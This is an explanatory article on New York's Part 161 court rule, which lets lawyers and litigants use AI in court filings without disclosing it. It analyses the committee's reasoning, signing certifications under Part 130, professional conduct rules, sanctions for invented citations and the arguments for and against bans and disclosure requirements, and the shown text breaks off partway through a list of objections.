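# New York's court advisory committee and lawyers' use of AI in court filings

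## The committee, its report and how New York court rules are made

Lawyers and people representing themselves may use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare documents they file in New York's state courts. Under a statewide policy that took effect on June 1, 2026, as Part 161 of the court rules, judges should neither forbid this nor require filers to disclose it when they file. The policy is based on an older principle that whoever signs a court document is responsible for its contents, whatever tools were used to draft it. Some courts elsewhere require filers to disclose that they used AI, and a few forbid its use.

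The policy began as a recommendation from an advisory committee. On January 8, 2026, the Unified Court System (UCS) published the *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) by its Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts. The Chief Judge heads the UCS, and the Chief Administrative Judge runs it from day to day. The committee recommended that courts let lawyers and litigants use generative AI to prepare court papers, provided they meet the duties that already apply to anyone who files. It also recommended that courts not require them to disclose that use when they file. These recommendations were not binding when published, because the committee can draft and recommend rules but cannot make them, and its draft rule was still awaiting a decision.

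Keckley (2026) correctly attributed the view to the committee, but the headline, *NY Courts Open To Attys Using AI To Prep Filings*, reads as though the courts had already decided. Bloomberg Law's headline, *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026), was more accurate because the policy was a proposal.

### Invented citations and the search for guidance

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that is trained on a large body of existing material and produces text or other content in response to a user's prompt. A hallucination is false or invented material in the output, such as a citation to a court decision that does not exist. The committee thought "confabulation" was more accurate, since software does not hallucinate, but kept "hallucination" because it is the common term.

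Invented citations are especially damaging in court because legal argument depends heavily on earlier decisions. An opponent who checks a fictitious case wastes time searching for it. If nobody checks, a judge may rely on the case.

By 2025 courts were regularly receiving such citations. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts wrote that lawyers and unrepresented litigants were using generative AI more and more often, and that various courts had received papers with hallucinations that the filer had not removed. The committee called the reports "surprisingly persistent". Many New York judges wanted to know what to do when a filing appeared to contain fictitious material. The committee cited news coverage and a handful of court decisions rather than a count of New York filings, so its account shows that the problem was real and recurring but gives little indication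 of how common it was.

Some judges had already made their own rules. The committee cited those of individual judges in Kings, New York, Chautauqua and Westchester counties, and a protocol of the Surrogate's Court in Suffolk County, which handles wills and estates. In June 2025 an advisory council for the Commercial Division, the branch of New York's main trial court that hears larger business disputes, also proposed a rule. According to *A Tool to Locate but Not Analyze* (2025), the council acknowledged in its draft that using generative AI might be in a client's best interests, but still sought to regulate papers filed in that division. The committee advised against adopting the proposal, mainly because it wanted any such rule to apply throughout the court system.

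Rules on AI in court filings tend to call for disclosure, certification or both. A disclosure requirement means filers must tell the court that they used AI. A certification is a filer's assurance that the paper has been properly checked, given either expressly, in a separate statement about AI, or implicitly, by signing. The committee opposed disclosure requirements and relied on the certification that a signature already implies.

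A "paper" here is any document, other than evidence, that a lawyer or party prepares for submission to a court. Examples include a brief or memorandum (written legal argument), an affidavit or affirmation (a formal statement of fact), and a pleading (which sets out a claim or defense). The exclusion of evidence matters because the committee takes nearly the opposite view of disclosure there. Whether a recording is authentic may depend on whether someone used AI to make or alter it, and the committee's subcommittee on evidence wanted lawyers to disclose AI-generated or AI-enhanced evidence in good time before trial.

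### The committee

Joseph A. Zayas, the Chief Administrative Judge, and Norman St. George, his first deputy, announced the committee on April 11, 2024, in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Joseph A. Zayas Names Advisory Panel* (2024). They asked it to examine how judges, court staff, lawyers and litigants use AI, to find ways in which AI could improve the courts, and to develop safeguards. The announcement listed nine areas for early study, including lawyers' use of AI, legal ethics, training, bias, access to justice and the authenticity of evidence, but not a rule on court papers. The committee itself decided that such a rule was urgent, along with a policy for judges and court staff, which took effect in October 2025.

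Three co-chairs lead the committee:

- Angela G. Iannacci is an Associate Justice of the Appellate Division, Second Department. The Appellate Division is the state's mid-level appeals court, and the area of its Second Department holds about half of New York's population.
- Stuart Levi is a partner at the law firm Skadden, with a background in computer science and a practice in technology transactions.
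- Jason Schultz is a law professor at New York University who directs its technology law clinic, and formerly worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and in the White House science office.

Under the administrative order that governs the committee, the Chief Administrative Judge appoints the co-chairs and at least 25 members for renewable two-year terms, and can remove them at will. The committee now has more than 40 members, more than half of them judges or court employees. Its counsel, Karl Pflanz, is also Zayas's senior principal law clerk. So the official who would eventually sign the rule had picked the people who drafted it, and had a close aide working with them. These ties make it less surprising that the committee's advice was adopted, though they don't make the advice any worse.

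Members from outside the court system include State Attorney General Letitia James, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg, two state legislators who work on technology (Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly member Clyde Vanel), the president of the state trial lawyers' association, and a senior official of a legal aid society. Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo, co-wrote a 2023 article questioning whether courts need disclosure and certification rules for generative AI. The committee cites that article to support its position.

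Bruce Jackson, an associate general counsel at Microsoft, is also a member. Microsoft has an interest in the subject because the court system has approved several of the company's AI products for judges and staff. Jackson sat on the subcommittee on bias, not the ones that worked on the staff policy or the rule for court papers, though both proposals went out in the name of the whole committee.

Six subcommittees do much of the committee's work. They cover access to the courts, bias, court administration, evidence, the use of generative AI by lawyers and in dispute resolution, and the training and professional ethics of judges and lawyers.

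The subcommittee on lawyering, led by Paul Gupta of the state bar association's dispute resolution section, surveyed AI rules for court filings across the country and helped draft New York's rule. As of August 2025, its other members were an appellate justice, the judge who coordinates matrimonial cases statewide and two lawyers in private practice, with an outside adviser from the American Arbitration Association. Nobody on the subcommittee came from a legal aid organization. The legal aid members and advisers sat on the subcommittees for access and bias, although the rule also applies to people without lawyers.

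### What else is in the report

According to the New York State Unified Court System's January 8 news release, *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026), the report is 154 pages long. Most of that is appendices; the main text is 24 pages, about three of which discuss court papers. The committee also reviewed chatbots and other tools that help people find their way through the courts, and it is working toward a pilot project in Nassau County Family Court, where AI would help people without lawyers complete intake forms. It warned that AI tools trained on historical data can reproduce racial disparities, especially in bail and sentencing decisions. It sorted AI-related evidence into four types, from openly acknowledged facial recognition to suspected deepfakes, and drafted sample jury instructions. It also reported on trials of AI-assisted legal research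 products and on training for judges, and suggested uses for AI in court administration, such as redacting documents and managing case inventories.

The court system's news release listed the proposal on court papers as one of nine highlights. The release described a model rule requiring conscientious use but did not mention the committee's opposition to bans and disclosure requirements, which was the part the legal press reported.

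### How advice becomes a rule

The New York legislature has power over court procedure. Article VI, section 30 of the state constitution, *Regulation of jurisdiction, practice and procedure of the courts* (New York State Senate, 2014), allows it to delegate that power to a court or to the Chief Administrator of the Courts, and to modify the delegation later. The Chief Administrator can use the delegated power only with the advice and consent of the Administrative Board of the Courts.

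Section 210 of the Judiciary Law, *Administrative officers of the unified court system* (2014), gives a Chief Administrator who is a judge the title of Chief Administrative Judge, which is Zayas's position. It also makes the Chief Judge the chair of the Administrative Board, whose other members are the presiding justices of the Appellate Division's four departments. These five people therefore decide whether a proposed rule of practice goes ahead. Section 213, *Functions of the administrative board of the courts*, confirms the Board's power to give or withhold consent.

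Advisory committees have a much smaller role. The Chief Administrator may create them for assistance under section 212, *Functions of the chief administrator of the courts* (2025). Part 80 of the court rules, published by the New York State Unified Court System, gives their function only as "to advise".

In *Bloom v. Crosson*, a New York court explained that whether the Chief Administrator needs the Board's consent depends on where the power comes from. The Chief Administrator needs it when the legislature has delegated power over practice and procedure. The Chief Judge can also delegate powers over the running of the courts. Under Part 80, the Chief Administrator can use these to adopt administrative rules for the trial courts after consulting the Board or the appropriate Appellate Division. Zayas adopted Part 161 through the process that requires consent. The New York State Unified Court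 System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), which created the rule, invokes the Board's "advice and consent".

A committee first sends the Board a draft and a memorandum explaining it. The Board then decides whether to release the draft for public comment. If it does, anyone may comment by email. Bar associations publicize these requests, as the Asian American Bar Association of New York did for this proposal in its *Request for Public Comment from NY Courts on Proposed Rule Changes*. Finally, if the Board consents, the Chief Administrative Judge signs an administrative order that adds the text, with or without changes, to the rules.

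A proposal can stall before adoption. The New York State Office of Court Administration's *Requests for Public Comment*, a running list of proposals and their outcomes, records the adoption of most of the older ones but shows none for the Commercial Division's AI rule, whose comment period ended in August 2025. The list also shows that lawyers' ethics rules, the Rules of Professional Conduct, are changed separately, through joint orders of the Appellate Division. Part 161 therefore applies alongside the ethics rules and does not amend them. The legislature has final authority over practice and procedure. Even the Chief Judge's policies on such rules are subject to its reserved power, according to the New York State Senate's text of section 211 of the Judiciary Law.

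### Two meanings of "part"

New York court officials use the word "part" for two unrelated things, sometimes in the same sentence. One is a chapter of the court rules, such as Part 161, which covers AI in court papers, or the older Part 130, which covers signatures and frivolous conduct.

The other is a judge's own division of a court, with its own docket. The Chief Administrator establishes "parts of court" in this sense and assigns judges to them. A part rule is therefore a rule that one judge sets for cases in that judge's courtroom. Part rules also have a constitutional basis, because section 30 lets individual courts adopt their own regulations as long as these are consistent with statutes and general rules.

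A 2025 entry on the New York State Office of Court Administration's list uses "part" in both senses, proposing a new Part 48 on "Veterans Treatment Court parts". Capitalization doesn't reliably separate the two, since the committee sometimes writes "Part rules" when it means the rules of individual judges. A number after the word is a better sign that it refers to a chapter. Readers need this distinction to understand Part 161, because that chapter comes with a model rule that judges may choose to adopt as a part rule.

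### From proposal to rule

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 24, 2025 | The co-chairs address their memorandum supporting Part 161 to the Administrative Board |
| November 17, 2025 | The Office of Court Administration posts the proposal for public comment |
| December 29, 2025 | The comment period ends |
| January 8, 2026 | The UCS releases the committee's report, which bears the date December 2025 |
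| March 25, 2026 | The Chief Administrative Judge issues the order adopting Part 161 |
| June 1, 2026 | Part 161 takes effect |

The draft rule became public in November, and the public had six weeks to comment on it. The report came out ten days after the deadline. Lawyers who first heard of the proposal from the news coverage in January had already missed the chance to comment. The order came eleven weeks after the report and made some changes to the draft, mainly extending the rule from generative AI to AI in general. On June 2, 2026, the day after the rule took effect, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) notified lawyers through the state bar association that they could use AI in their submissions without disclosing it, and reminded them to review their papers carefully.

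## What signing a court paper certifies

The committee relies on the signature instead of a disclosure requirement, so the strength of its case depends on what the signer certifies. Under New York's rules, the signer certifies less than the committee suggests in its summary.

### Who signs, and what they certify

Section 130-1.1a of the New York State Unified Court System's *Part 130. Costs And Sanctions* (22 NYCRR Part 130) requires an attorney to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper that goes to the court or to another party. A party without an attorney must sign personally. The court must strike an unsigned paper if the attorney or party doesn't sign it promptly after learning of the omission, unless there is good cause not to strike it.

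A lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that its contents are not frivolous, even if the paper does not say so and the lawyer has never thought about certification. In *QPI-XXV, LLC v. Lame*, a tenant's motion papers were properly signed but did not state that their contents were not frivolous, and the court noted that no rule requires such a statement.

One signature can also cover several documents. The Appellate Division, Second Department's 2018 guidance, *Complying with the Signing Requirement of 22 NYCRR 130-1.1-a*, allows any attorney in a firm to sign. For a motion, signing the notice of motion is enough if the notice lists the accompanying papers. A partner who signs only the notice may therefore be certifying documents that other people wrote.

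Under section 130-1.1a, the signer certifies that the paper and its contentions are not frivolous, as far as the signer knows and believes after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". So someone who made such an inquiry and believed that every citation was genuine has certified truthfully, even if one turns out to be fake. On a paper that starts a case, the signer also gives assurances about how the lawyer obtained the case.

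The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts left this limit out when it wrote, in its report and in its memorandum to the Administrative Board, that a signer certifies that the paper contains no false statements of material fact and no frivolous legal arguments. Without the limit, the certification sounds close to a guarantee, when the signer's duty is to take reasonable care.

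Paykin (2026), opposing a mandatory disclosure bill in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, quotes the reasonable-inquiry limit but gives it little weight, arguing that filing a hallucinated case fails the certification "on its face". That is true only if any reasonable inquiry would have included looking up the case, as it usually would. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, a Suffolk County decision, Kevins (2026) quoted another New York judge's finding that a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the problem immediately. Subtler errors, such as one altered word in a genuine quotation, are easier to miss even with a proper check.

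### Frivolous conduct and its penalties

Under section 130-1.1, conduct is frivolous if any of these is true:

- It is completely without merit in law, and no reasonable argument for extending, modifying or reversing existing law can support it.
- Its main purpose is to delay the case, or to harass or maliciously injure someone.
- It involves asserting material facts that are false.

In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier*, New York's first appellate decision on sanctions for misusing generative AI, the Appellate Division's Third Department treated citing an invented case as a lack of legal merit rather than a false statement of fact. Writing for the court, Fisher (2026) reasoned that fabricated authorities are not "existing law", so they cannot support an argument for changing the law either. Fisher also noted that courts have found fake citations sanctionable even where the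 legal principle was correct.

Under Fisher's reasoning, submitting a fabricated authority is itself frivolous conduct, so a lawyer could not excuse it by arguing that several genuine cases support the same contention. *LeTennier* was an extreme case, with at least 23 fabricated authorities in five filings, so a court could still treat a single fake more leniently.

The tests for legal merit and false facts do not depend on what the filer knew. The court considers the filer's care and knowledge afterward. It must take into account the circumstances, including how much time there was to investigate, and whether the filer continued once the lack of a basis was apparent, should have been apparent, or had come to the filer's attention. Even then, the court may choose not to impose a penalty. A careful lawyer who misses an error has therefore certified the paper truthfully and has a good argument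 for leniency, but is not automatically immune from a penalty.

A court can penalize frivolous conduct with costs, sanctions or both. Costs reimburse the other side for reasonable expenses and attorney's fees resulting from the conduct. Sanctions are financial penalties, which lawyers pay to the Lawyers' Fund for Client Protection and other parties pay to the state. Section 130-1.2 limits sanctions to $10,000 for a "single occurrence of frivolous conduct", a phrase that Part 130 does not define. The limit does not mention costs, so the total can be higher. Section 130-2.2, which covers lawyers who miss court appearances without good cause, supports that reading because it sets a $2,500 limit on sanctions and costs together.

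A court can impose sanctions for frivolous conduct at a party's request or on its own initiative, after giving the person concerned a reasonable chance to be heard. It must explain in writing what the conduct was, why it was frivolous and why the amount is appropriate. The lawyer, the client or both may have to pay, and so may the lawyer's firm. In June 2026, an appeals court sanctioned a lawyer and the lawyer's firm over the same brief, Mealey's reported in *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). Making a frivolous motion for sanctions also counts as frivolous conduct.

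According to Paykin, a separate statute lets courts award up to $10,000 in attorney's fees for frivolous conduct in tort actions, such as personal injury claims. Part 130 does not apply to requests for costs or fees under that statute.

### The gap in criminal cases

Part 130 sanctions apply only in a "civil action or proceeding". Part 130 also excludes town and village courts, small claims, and three kinds of Family Court case: juvenile delinquency, family offenses, and cases about young people the law calls "persons in need of supervision". The Appellate Division, Second Department, treats the signing requirement as having the same limits, and its guidance lists criminal cases among the exceptions.

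Part 130 allows penalties against prosecutors' and public defenders' offices. This does not necessarily give it a wider reach, because these offices also appear in civil proceedings such as habeas corpus, in which a person in custody challenges the detention. The practice rules in the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* for the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, require "all papers" to comply with applicable rules, "particularly the signing requirement", and make no exception for criminal appeals. Even if that extends the signing requirement to those appeals, it does not extend Part 130's financial penalties to them.

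Part 161 expressly covers criminal cases, but Part 130, the rule the committee mainly relied on, does not. The New York State Unified Court System may have noticed this gap. The draft model rule traced the signer's certification to "existing rules" and cited Part 130. The adopted version refers to "existing authority" and cites Part 130 only as an example, but it does not identify another source.

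In criminal cases, lawyers' duties come mainly from the Rules of Professional Conduct. Section 487 of the Judiciary Law also makes it a misdemeanor for a lawyer to intentionally deceive a court or party, and lets the victim claim triple damages. Paykin suggests that reckless disregard for whether a case is real would be enough to violate section 487, but the statutory text Paykin quotes requires "intent to deceive". Neither the rules nor section 487 covers a defendant who has no lawyer.

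### The model rule's unqualified assurance

If a judge adopts Part 161's model rule, anyone who signs a paper also certifies that it was carefully reviewed and "that the paper contains no such fabricated or fictitious content". Unlike the Part 130 certification, this one is not qualified by the signer's knowledge, belief and reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who carefully reviews a brief but misses an invented quotation has therefore made a false certification under the model rule, though not under Part 130.

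Good arguments support a less strict reading of the model rule. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts told the Administrative Board that no new duty was necessary, and presented the model rule as a reminder of existing duties. A judge's own rules must also be consistent with general court rules, including Part 130. The model rule provides only that a signer who falls short "may be subject to sanction or other remedial action", without specifying an amount. In a civil case, a judge who wanted to impose a fine would probably use Part 130 and have to weigh the circumstances it lists.

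The model rule's wording, however, supports a stricter reading. Signers must "independently ensure" that a paper contains nothing fabricated, which describes a result, not just an effort to reach it. The drafters could have copied the reasonable-inquiry limit from the section they cited if they had wanted to keep it. Until an appeals court resolves the point, a lawyer in a courtroom where the model rule applies has reason to treat the assurance as a guarantee.

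Judges have not always separated the two standards. Two months before Part 161 was adopted, Kevins quoted the committee's unqualified description of the signature and immediately applied the reasonable-inquiry test. The difference did not matter in that case because Kevins found that there had been no reasonable inquiry.

### Professional duties and the word "knowingly"

Lawyers, unlike their clients, must also follow the Rules of Professional Conduct. The New York State Bar Association's *NY Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) prints the rules with comments the association wrote as guidance. Breaking a rule can lead to professional discipline, whose severity depends partly on how willful and serious the violation was. Judges also consider these rules in sanctions hearings. In *Cassata*, the judge ordered a lawyer and her firm to answer allegations under both Part 130 and a long list of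 professional rules.

Rule 3.3(a)(1), on candor to the court, prohibits a lawyer from "knowingly" making a false statement of fact or law. It also prohibits knowingly failing to correct a false statement of material fact or law that the lawyer made earlier. A comment confirms that these duties bind both prosecutors and defense lawyers in criminal cases. The committee's summary omits "knowingly" and doesn't mention that the duty to correct applies only to material statements.

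The committee's wording omits "knowingly," so under it every lawyer who files a fake citation has violated the ban on false statements. Under the rule itself, a lawyer who honestly believed that an invented case was real has not violated the ban, however careless that belief was. "Knowingly" means with actual knowledge, although a court or disciplinary body may infer that knowledge from the circumstances. The New York State Unified Court System's *22 NYCRR Part 1200* page records amendments to the rule on terminology that took effect on the same day as Part 161, and the current text still requires actual knowledge.

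Kevins came close to the committee's version by quoting a federal decision based on the 2023 article that committee member Maura Grossman co-wrote. According to the quotation, citing nonexistent case law is making a false statement to a court, whether or not AI supplied it. Such a citation is a false statement, but a lawyer violates Rule 3.3 only by making it knowingly.

The rule applies most strongly after someone points out the error. Once an opponent reports that a case cannot be found, the lawyer can hardly keep believing the case exists without checking. In *LeTennier*, the lawyer cited more than half of the fake cases after being put on notice, which troubled the court most. Fisher included the word "knowingly" when quoting Rule 3.3.

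Rule 3.1 prohibits frivolous claims and defines "frivolous" much as Part 130 does, except that the lawyer must "knowingly" advance the unwarranted claim or assert the false fact. A filing can therefore be frivolous under Part 130 but not under Rule 3.1.

Rules 1.1 and 1.3 are more relevant to carelessness, because a lawyer can fall short of both without knowing that anything is wrong. Rule 1.1 concerns competence, which includes the thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the work. In its comments, the New York State Bar Association advises lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of the technology they use. Rule 1.3 requires reasonable diligence and prohibits neglecting a client's matter.

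Rule 5.1 requires firms to supervise their lawyers adequately, taking account of each lawyer's experience, the amount of work and the likelihood of ethical problems. Partners and supervisors are responsible for another lawyer's violation if they ordered or knowingly approved it, or if they knew or should have known of it in time to prevent or limit the harm. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the actual knowledge required for a violation of Rule 3.3.

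Rule 5.3 creates similar duties toward nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. Paykin reads it as requiring lawyers to supervise AI tools as they would nonlawyer assistants. This is an analogy, since the rule covers the work and conduct of "nonlawyers", though its comments extend it to outside services such as online document storage. Fisher reached much the same result without relying on Rule 5.3. Lawyers must check the facts and citations in every filing, whether the draft came from AI, a paralegal, an intern or another attorney.

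Rule 8.4 defines misconduct more broadly, to include dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation, as well as conduct "prejudicial to the administration of justice". The ban on prejudicial conduct does not explicitly require knowledge. But the rule's comments reserve it for substantial harm comparable to obstruction of justice, so one honest mistake in a brief would rarely qualify.

### One invented case among eight

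Suppose a lawyer signs a brief in an ordinary civil case in New York's main trial court. The brief cites seven real cases and one that an AI tool invented. The invented case supports an important point, and the opponent discovers that it doesn't exist. The table applies the rules to three possible signers as of filing. The entries are interpretations of the rules, not outcomes of decided cases.

| Rule | Checked nothing | Relied on an associate who had not checked | Checked and missed it |
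|---|---|---|---|
| Part 130 certification | False | False unless the reliance was reasonable | True if the check was reasonable |
| Part 130 frivolous conduct | Yes | Yes | Arguably, but the lawyer's care favors leniency |
| Model rule, if the judge has adopted it | False about the review and the content | False about the content, and about the review if nobody did one | True about the review, false about the content |
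| Rules 1.1 and 1.3 (competence, diligence) | Probable violation | Depends on how reasonable the reliance was | Probably no violation |
| Rules 3.1 and 3.3 (frivolous claims, candor) | No knowledge that the case was fake, but a possible false statement about checking | No violation without actual knowledge | No violation |
| Rules 5.1 and 5.3 (supervision) | Relevant only if others did the work | Violation if supervision was inadequate | Relevant only if others did the work |
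| Rule 8.4 (misconduct) | Possible | Unlikely without dishonesty | Unlikely |

Under the model rule, a lawyer's signature certifies that there was a careful review. The lawyer who checked nothing knew this was false when signing. That false statement of fact about the lawyer's own conduct could violate Rule 3.3 and amount to dishonesty under Rule 8.4, even though the lawyer believed the fake case was real. Part 130 supports a similar argument because its certification presupposes an inquiry, but the model rule makes the claim of review explicit, which is probably its most useful addition to the older rules.

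A partner who signs an associate's draft is still the one certifying it. Part 130 does not specify who must make the inquiry, so a partner can reasonably argue that an associate's thorough check counts. In the example, the associate made no such check. The partner's best defense would be that an experienced associate had confirmed opening and reading all eight cases. Merely having trusted the associate would be a weak defense, given Fisher's view that a lawyer who delegates work still has a duty to check it.

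The supervising attorney in *Cassata* told the court that nothing in his review had indicated a problem and that the firm's handbook had provisions on AI. A handbook helps show reasonable efforts under Rule 5.1, but it does not show that anyone checked the brief. The associate has duties too. Rule 5.2 protects a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable decision on an arguable question of professional duty, but whether a cited case exists is not such a question.

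A lawyer who checked the citations but missed a fake case may still have made a reasonable inquiry, depending on how the lawyer checked. Fisher explained that an invented case can have a realistic citation that leads to a different decision. A lawyer who confirmed that the citation led to a decision, but did not compare the case names, may not have made a reasonable inquiry. The defense is stronger if the lawyer read all eight cases before a late edit replaced one with the fake, especially under a tight deadline. The Part 130 certification could well be true in that situation, but the model rule's assurance about the content would still be false.

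Once the opponent identifies the fake case, all three lawyers must correct the statement under Rule 3.3 because it is material. Continuing to rely on the case would also count against them under Part 130, and if they did so with intent to deceive, section 487 could also apply. A careful lawyer who learns that the case is fake and leaves it in the brief is worse off under Rule 3.3 than a careless one who withdraws it the same day.

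## The committee's reasons for opposing a ban and mandatory disclosure

The committee saw little that a ban on AI or a disclosure requirement could add, because whoever signs a filing is already responsible for its contents. The co-chairs devoted about a paragraph to each proposal in their October 2025 memorandum to the Administrative Board. Their reasoning is clear, but they pass quickly over some serious objections, and other parts of the committee's report make a few of their premises look weaker.

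### The case against a ban

The co-chairs gave two reasons for not banning AI. First, software vendors are building AI into ordinary applications, so a person preparing a court paper may be using it while "excusably unaware" of doing so. Second, they said AI, particularly generative AI, has many legitimate and valuable uses in legal work, which a ban would prevent.

The practical reason is a good argument against banning every kind of AI. Paykin lists everyday features that rely on machine learning, such as grammar suggestions in Microsoft Word, predictive text on a phone and the software that makes a scanned exhibit searchable. Few lawyers would think that using these features meant writing a brief with AI, and a judge could hardly punish them for using them.

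A court could, however, adopt a narrower ban that forbids only asking a program to compose text for a court paper, which nobody does by accident. The draft's definition of generative AI would not quite work for this, because it covers any program "capable of generating text" in response to prompts. Word now has such a feature, so a lawyer who used only its spelling checker would still be using a covered program. The committee's evidence subcommittee had a better approach. Borrowing from a practice note by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, it excluded technology that merely corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes or helps with formatting.

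Unknowing use of AI is a decisive objection to a broad ban but a weaker objection to a narrow one, under which it would be much rarer but would still occur. The lawyer who signs a brief may not know how a colleague drafted it. Search engines and research services also display AI-written summaries that users never requested, and a lawyer who copies a sentence from one may not think of that as drafting with AI.

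Enforcement is a bigger problem for a narrow ban. Grossman, Grimm and Brown pointed out in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023) that software often cannot tell AI-written text from human writing. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew its own detector because of low accuracy, and in one experiment a detector wrongly labeled the work of non-native English speakers as AI-written. The ban would therefore mainly constrain careful lawyers who obeyed it. A judge would usually discover a breach only when a filing contained an invented case, and existing rules already allow a penalty for that in most civil cases.

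The co-chairs' other reason was that a ban would block valuable uses. They wrote that a complete ban would serve no valid purpose "assuming that AI technology is used in responsible manner" and that filers mitigate all the risks. That is a large assumption, and it excludes the reason a judge would want a ban, which is that some filers do not check AI output. The co-chairs did not weigh the harm those filers cause against the time that others save.

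The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts reports some evidence of benefits from AI. In the summer of 2024, nearly 100 judges, court attorneys, law clerks and law librarians tried four AI-assisted research services. Most supported buying the Lexis and Westlaw products, and participants generally agreed that the time saved on preliminary research would probably make up for the time spent correcting errors. But the trial involved court personnel using specialized products. The policy the committee drafted for judges and staff describes general-purpose AI programs as "not suitable for legal writing and legal research". The committee nevertheless opposes banning lawyers and litigants from using those programs for the same work.

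These two positions are compatible. An employer can choose its employees' software and train them to use it, which a court cannot do for everyone who files. Advising people that a tool is unsuitable is also different from prohibiting it. A court could still allow specialized services for legal research but prohibit general chatbots, an option the co-chairs did not discuss. Its main drawback is that it would most burden people without lawyers, who, as Grossman, Grimm and Brown noted, may never have access to the paid services.

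The committee also wanted to avoid what the co-chairs called a "hodgepodge of conflicting part rules". Federal judges had already produced one, and lawyers had trouble keeping track of it. This is a good reason for a statewide rule, but not for any particular one, since a statewide disclosure requirement would be just as uniform. Florida's Supreme Court faced a similar patchwork in 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026), the court called local disclosure orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but replaced them with a requirement that lawyers certify that the decisions they cite exist and are referred to accurately.

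### The dilemma about disclosure

The co-chairs opposed mandatory disclosure because they concluded that disclosure at filing would serve "no useful purpose", whether or not the filer had checked the paper properly. A filer who submits something false without a proper check faces sanctions or discipline even if AI was not involved, and if the filer has checked the paper, the use of AI is irrelevant. The co-chairs anticipated that some judges would want to read AI-assisted papers more skeptically, and answered that skepticism is unwarranted if the filer has complied with the duty to review.

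This is mostly right about who is at fault. A lawyer who cites a fictitious case without checking it is just as careless if it came from a colleague's old brief as if it came from AI. The claim that such a lawyer already faces a penalty is a little too strong, because Part 130's sanctions do not apply to criminal cases.

The dilemma also leaves out the filer who takes reasonable care to check a paper but misses an error. An opponent who knew that AI had helped draft the paper might look for the errors AI tends to make, such as a realistic citation to an invented case.

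A deeper problem is that the dilemma considers only what the filer did, when the purpose of disclosure is to inform everyone else. When a brief arrives, the judge cannot tell whether the lawyer checked it. Disclosing AI use would be useful if it helped the judge estimate the chance of an error, even though it would not change the lawyer's responsibility. The co-chairs' answer about skepticism doesn't address this, because it applies only "if the attorney or party has complied", and the skeptical judge doesn't know whether they have.

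### What disclosure could add

Disclosure might show judges and opponents which filings to check. How much it would help depends on how many people use AI and on whether careless filers disclose it. In a hypothetical example, a court receives 1,000 briefs. AI helped to draft 300 of them, and nine of those 300 cite invented cases. If everyone who used AI discloses it, a clerk can check 300 briefs, find all nine and skip the other 700.

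If six of the nine careless filers also fail to disclose, a clerk who checks only the disclosed briefs will find three of the nine. About 1.0 percent of the disclosed briefs would contain an invented case, compared with about 0.8 percent of the rest, so disclosure would barely help the clerk find the invented cases. Disclosure would also be less useful if more lawyers used AI. If AI helped with 900 of the 1,000 briefs and everyone disclosed it, the clerk could skip only 100 checks.

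Both problems are realistic. People who do not read the cases they cite may well not read a judge's rules about AI either. Grossman, Grimm and Brown predicted in 2023 that generative AI would "almost surely be ubiquitous" in legal technology within two years. That was probably premature for court papers, but disclosures become less useful for telling briefs apart as more lawyers use AI.

A second benefit might be that filers stop and check. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, Judge Kang defended a standing order on AI, which applies to all of a judge's cases or to a whole class of them. Lawyers facing sanctions kept arguing that they had not known generative AI could produce false information, and Kang saw the order as a way to educate lawyers and people who represent themselves.

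The committee took a similar view of the cause. It did not expect filers to misunderstand their duty to check or to evade it deliberately. It wanted to make them aware that AI invents things, and proposed to do so through a warning in the model rule and through educational guidelines. The weakness of this plan is that the information may not reach filers. They see the warning only if their judge adopts the model rule, and when the report came out the committee was still considering guidelines for lawyers and exploring materials for people without a lawyer.

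An express statement reaches each filer at the moment of filing. A lawyer can sign a brief without thinking about the certification that New York law attaches to the signature, but is less likely to overlook a sentence saying that the citations have been checked. That sentence need not mention AI; Florida's certification, for example, is about whether the cited decisions exist. The need for a prompt is therefore a good argument against relying on an implied certification alone, but a weak one for requiring lawyers to disclose AI use. The committee answers that the duty already exists, but this does not explain why courts should leave it unstated.

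Disclosure might also prevent harm, while sanctions come after it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, an example in the committee's report, a Georgia trial court issued an order that relied on cases AI had fabricated, and an appeals court had to vacate it. Punishing the lawyer could not have undone the effort that went into the appeal.

A disclosure prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, and a clerk or opponent who has time to check citations can check them in any filing, whether or not it discloses AI use. A more direct method would be to require a link to an authoritative source for each citation, as an article in the National Law Review proposes. An invented case would have no genuine page to link to, and lawyers would not have to say whether they used AI. Neither links nor disclosures would reveal that a real decision fails to support the point it is cited for.

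### The 2023 article and the problems of wording

Grossman, Grimm and Brown published their article soon after *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in Manhattan in which lawyers filed six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Federal judges issued standing orders on AI within days of the first news reports about the case. Paul Grimm is a retired federal judge who directs a judicial institute at Duke University, and Daniel Brown is a computer scientist. Maura Grossman sits on the committee, so the committee's agreement with the article is not independent support for the views of either.

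Grossman, Grimm and Brown raised five main objections to the orders:

- **Vagueness.** Some orders left it unclear which tools lawyers had to report, such as the editing program Grammarly.
- **Overbreadth.** One judge required disclosure if a filer had used AI "in any way", which includes tools that do not write anything.
- **Repetition.** Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the federal counterpart of New York's signing rule, already requires a reasonable inquiry.
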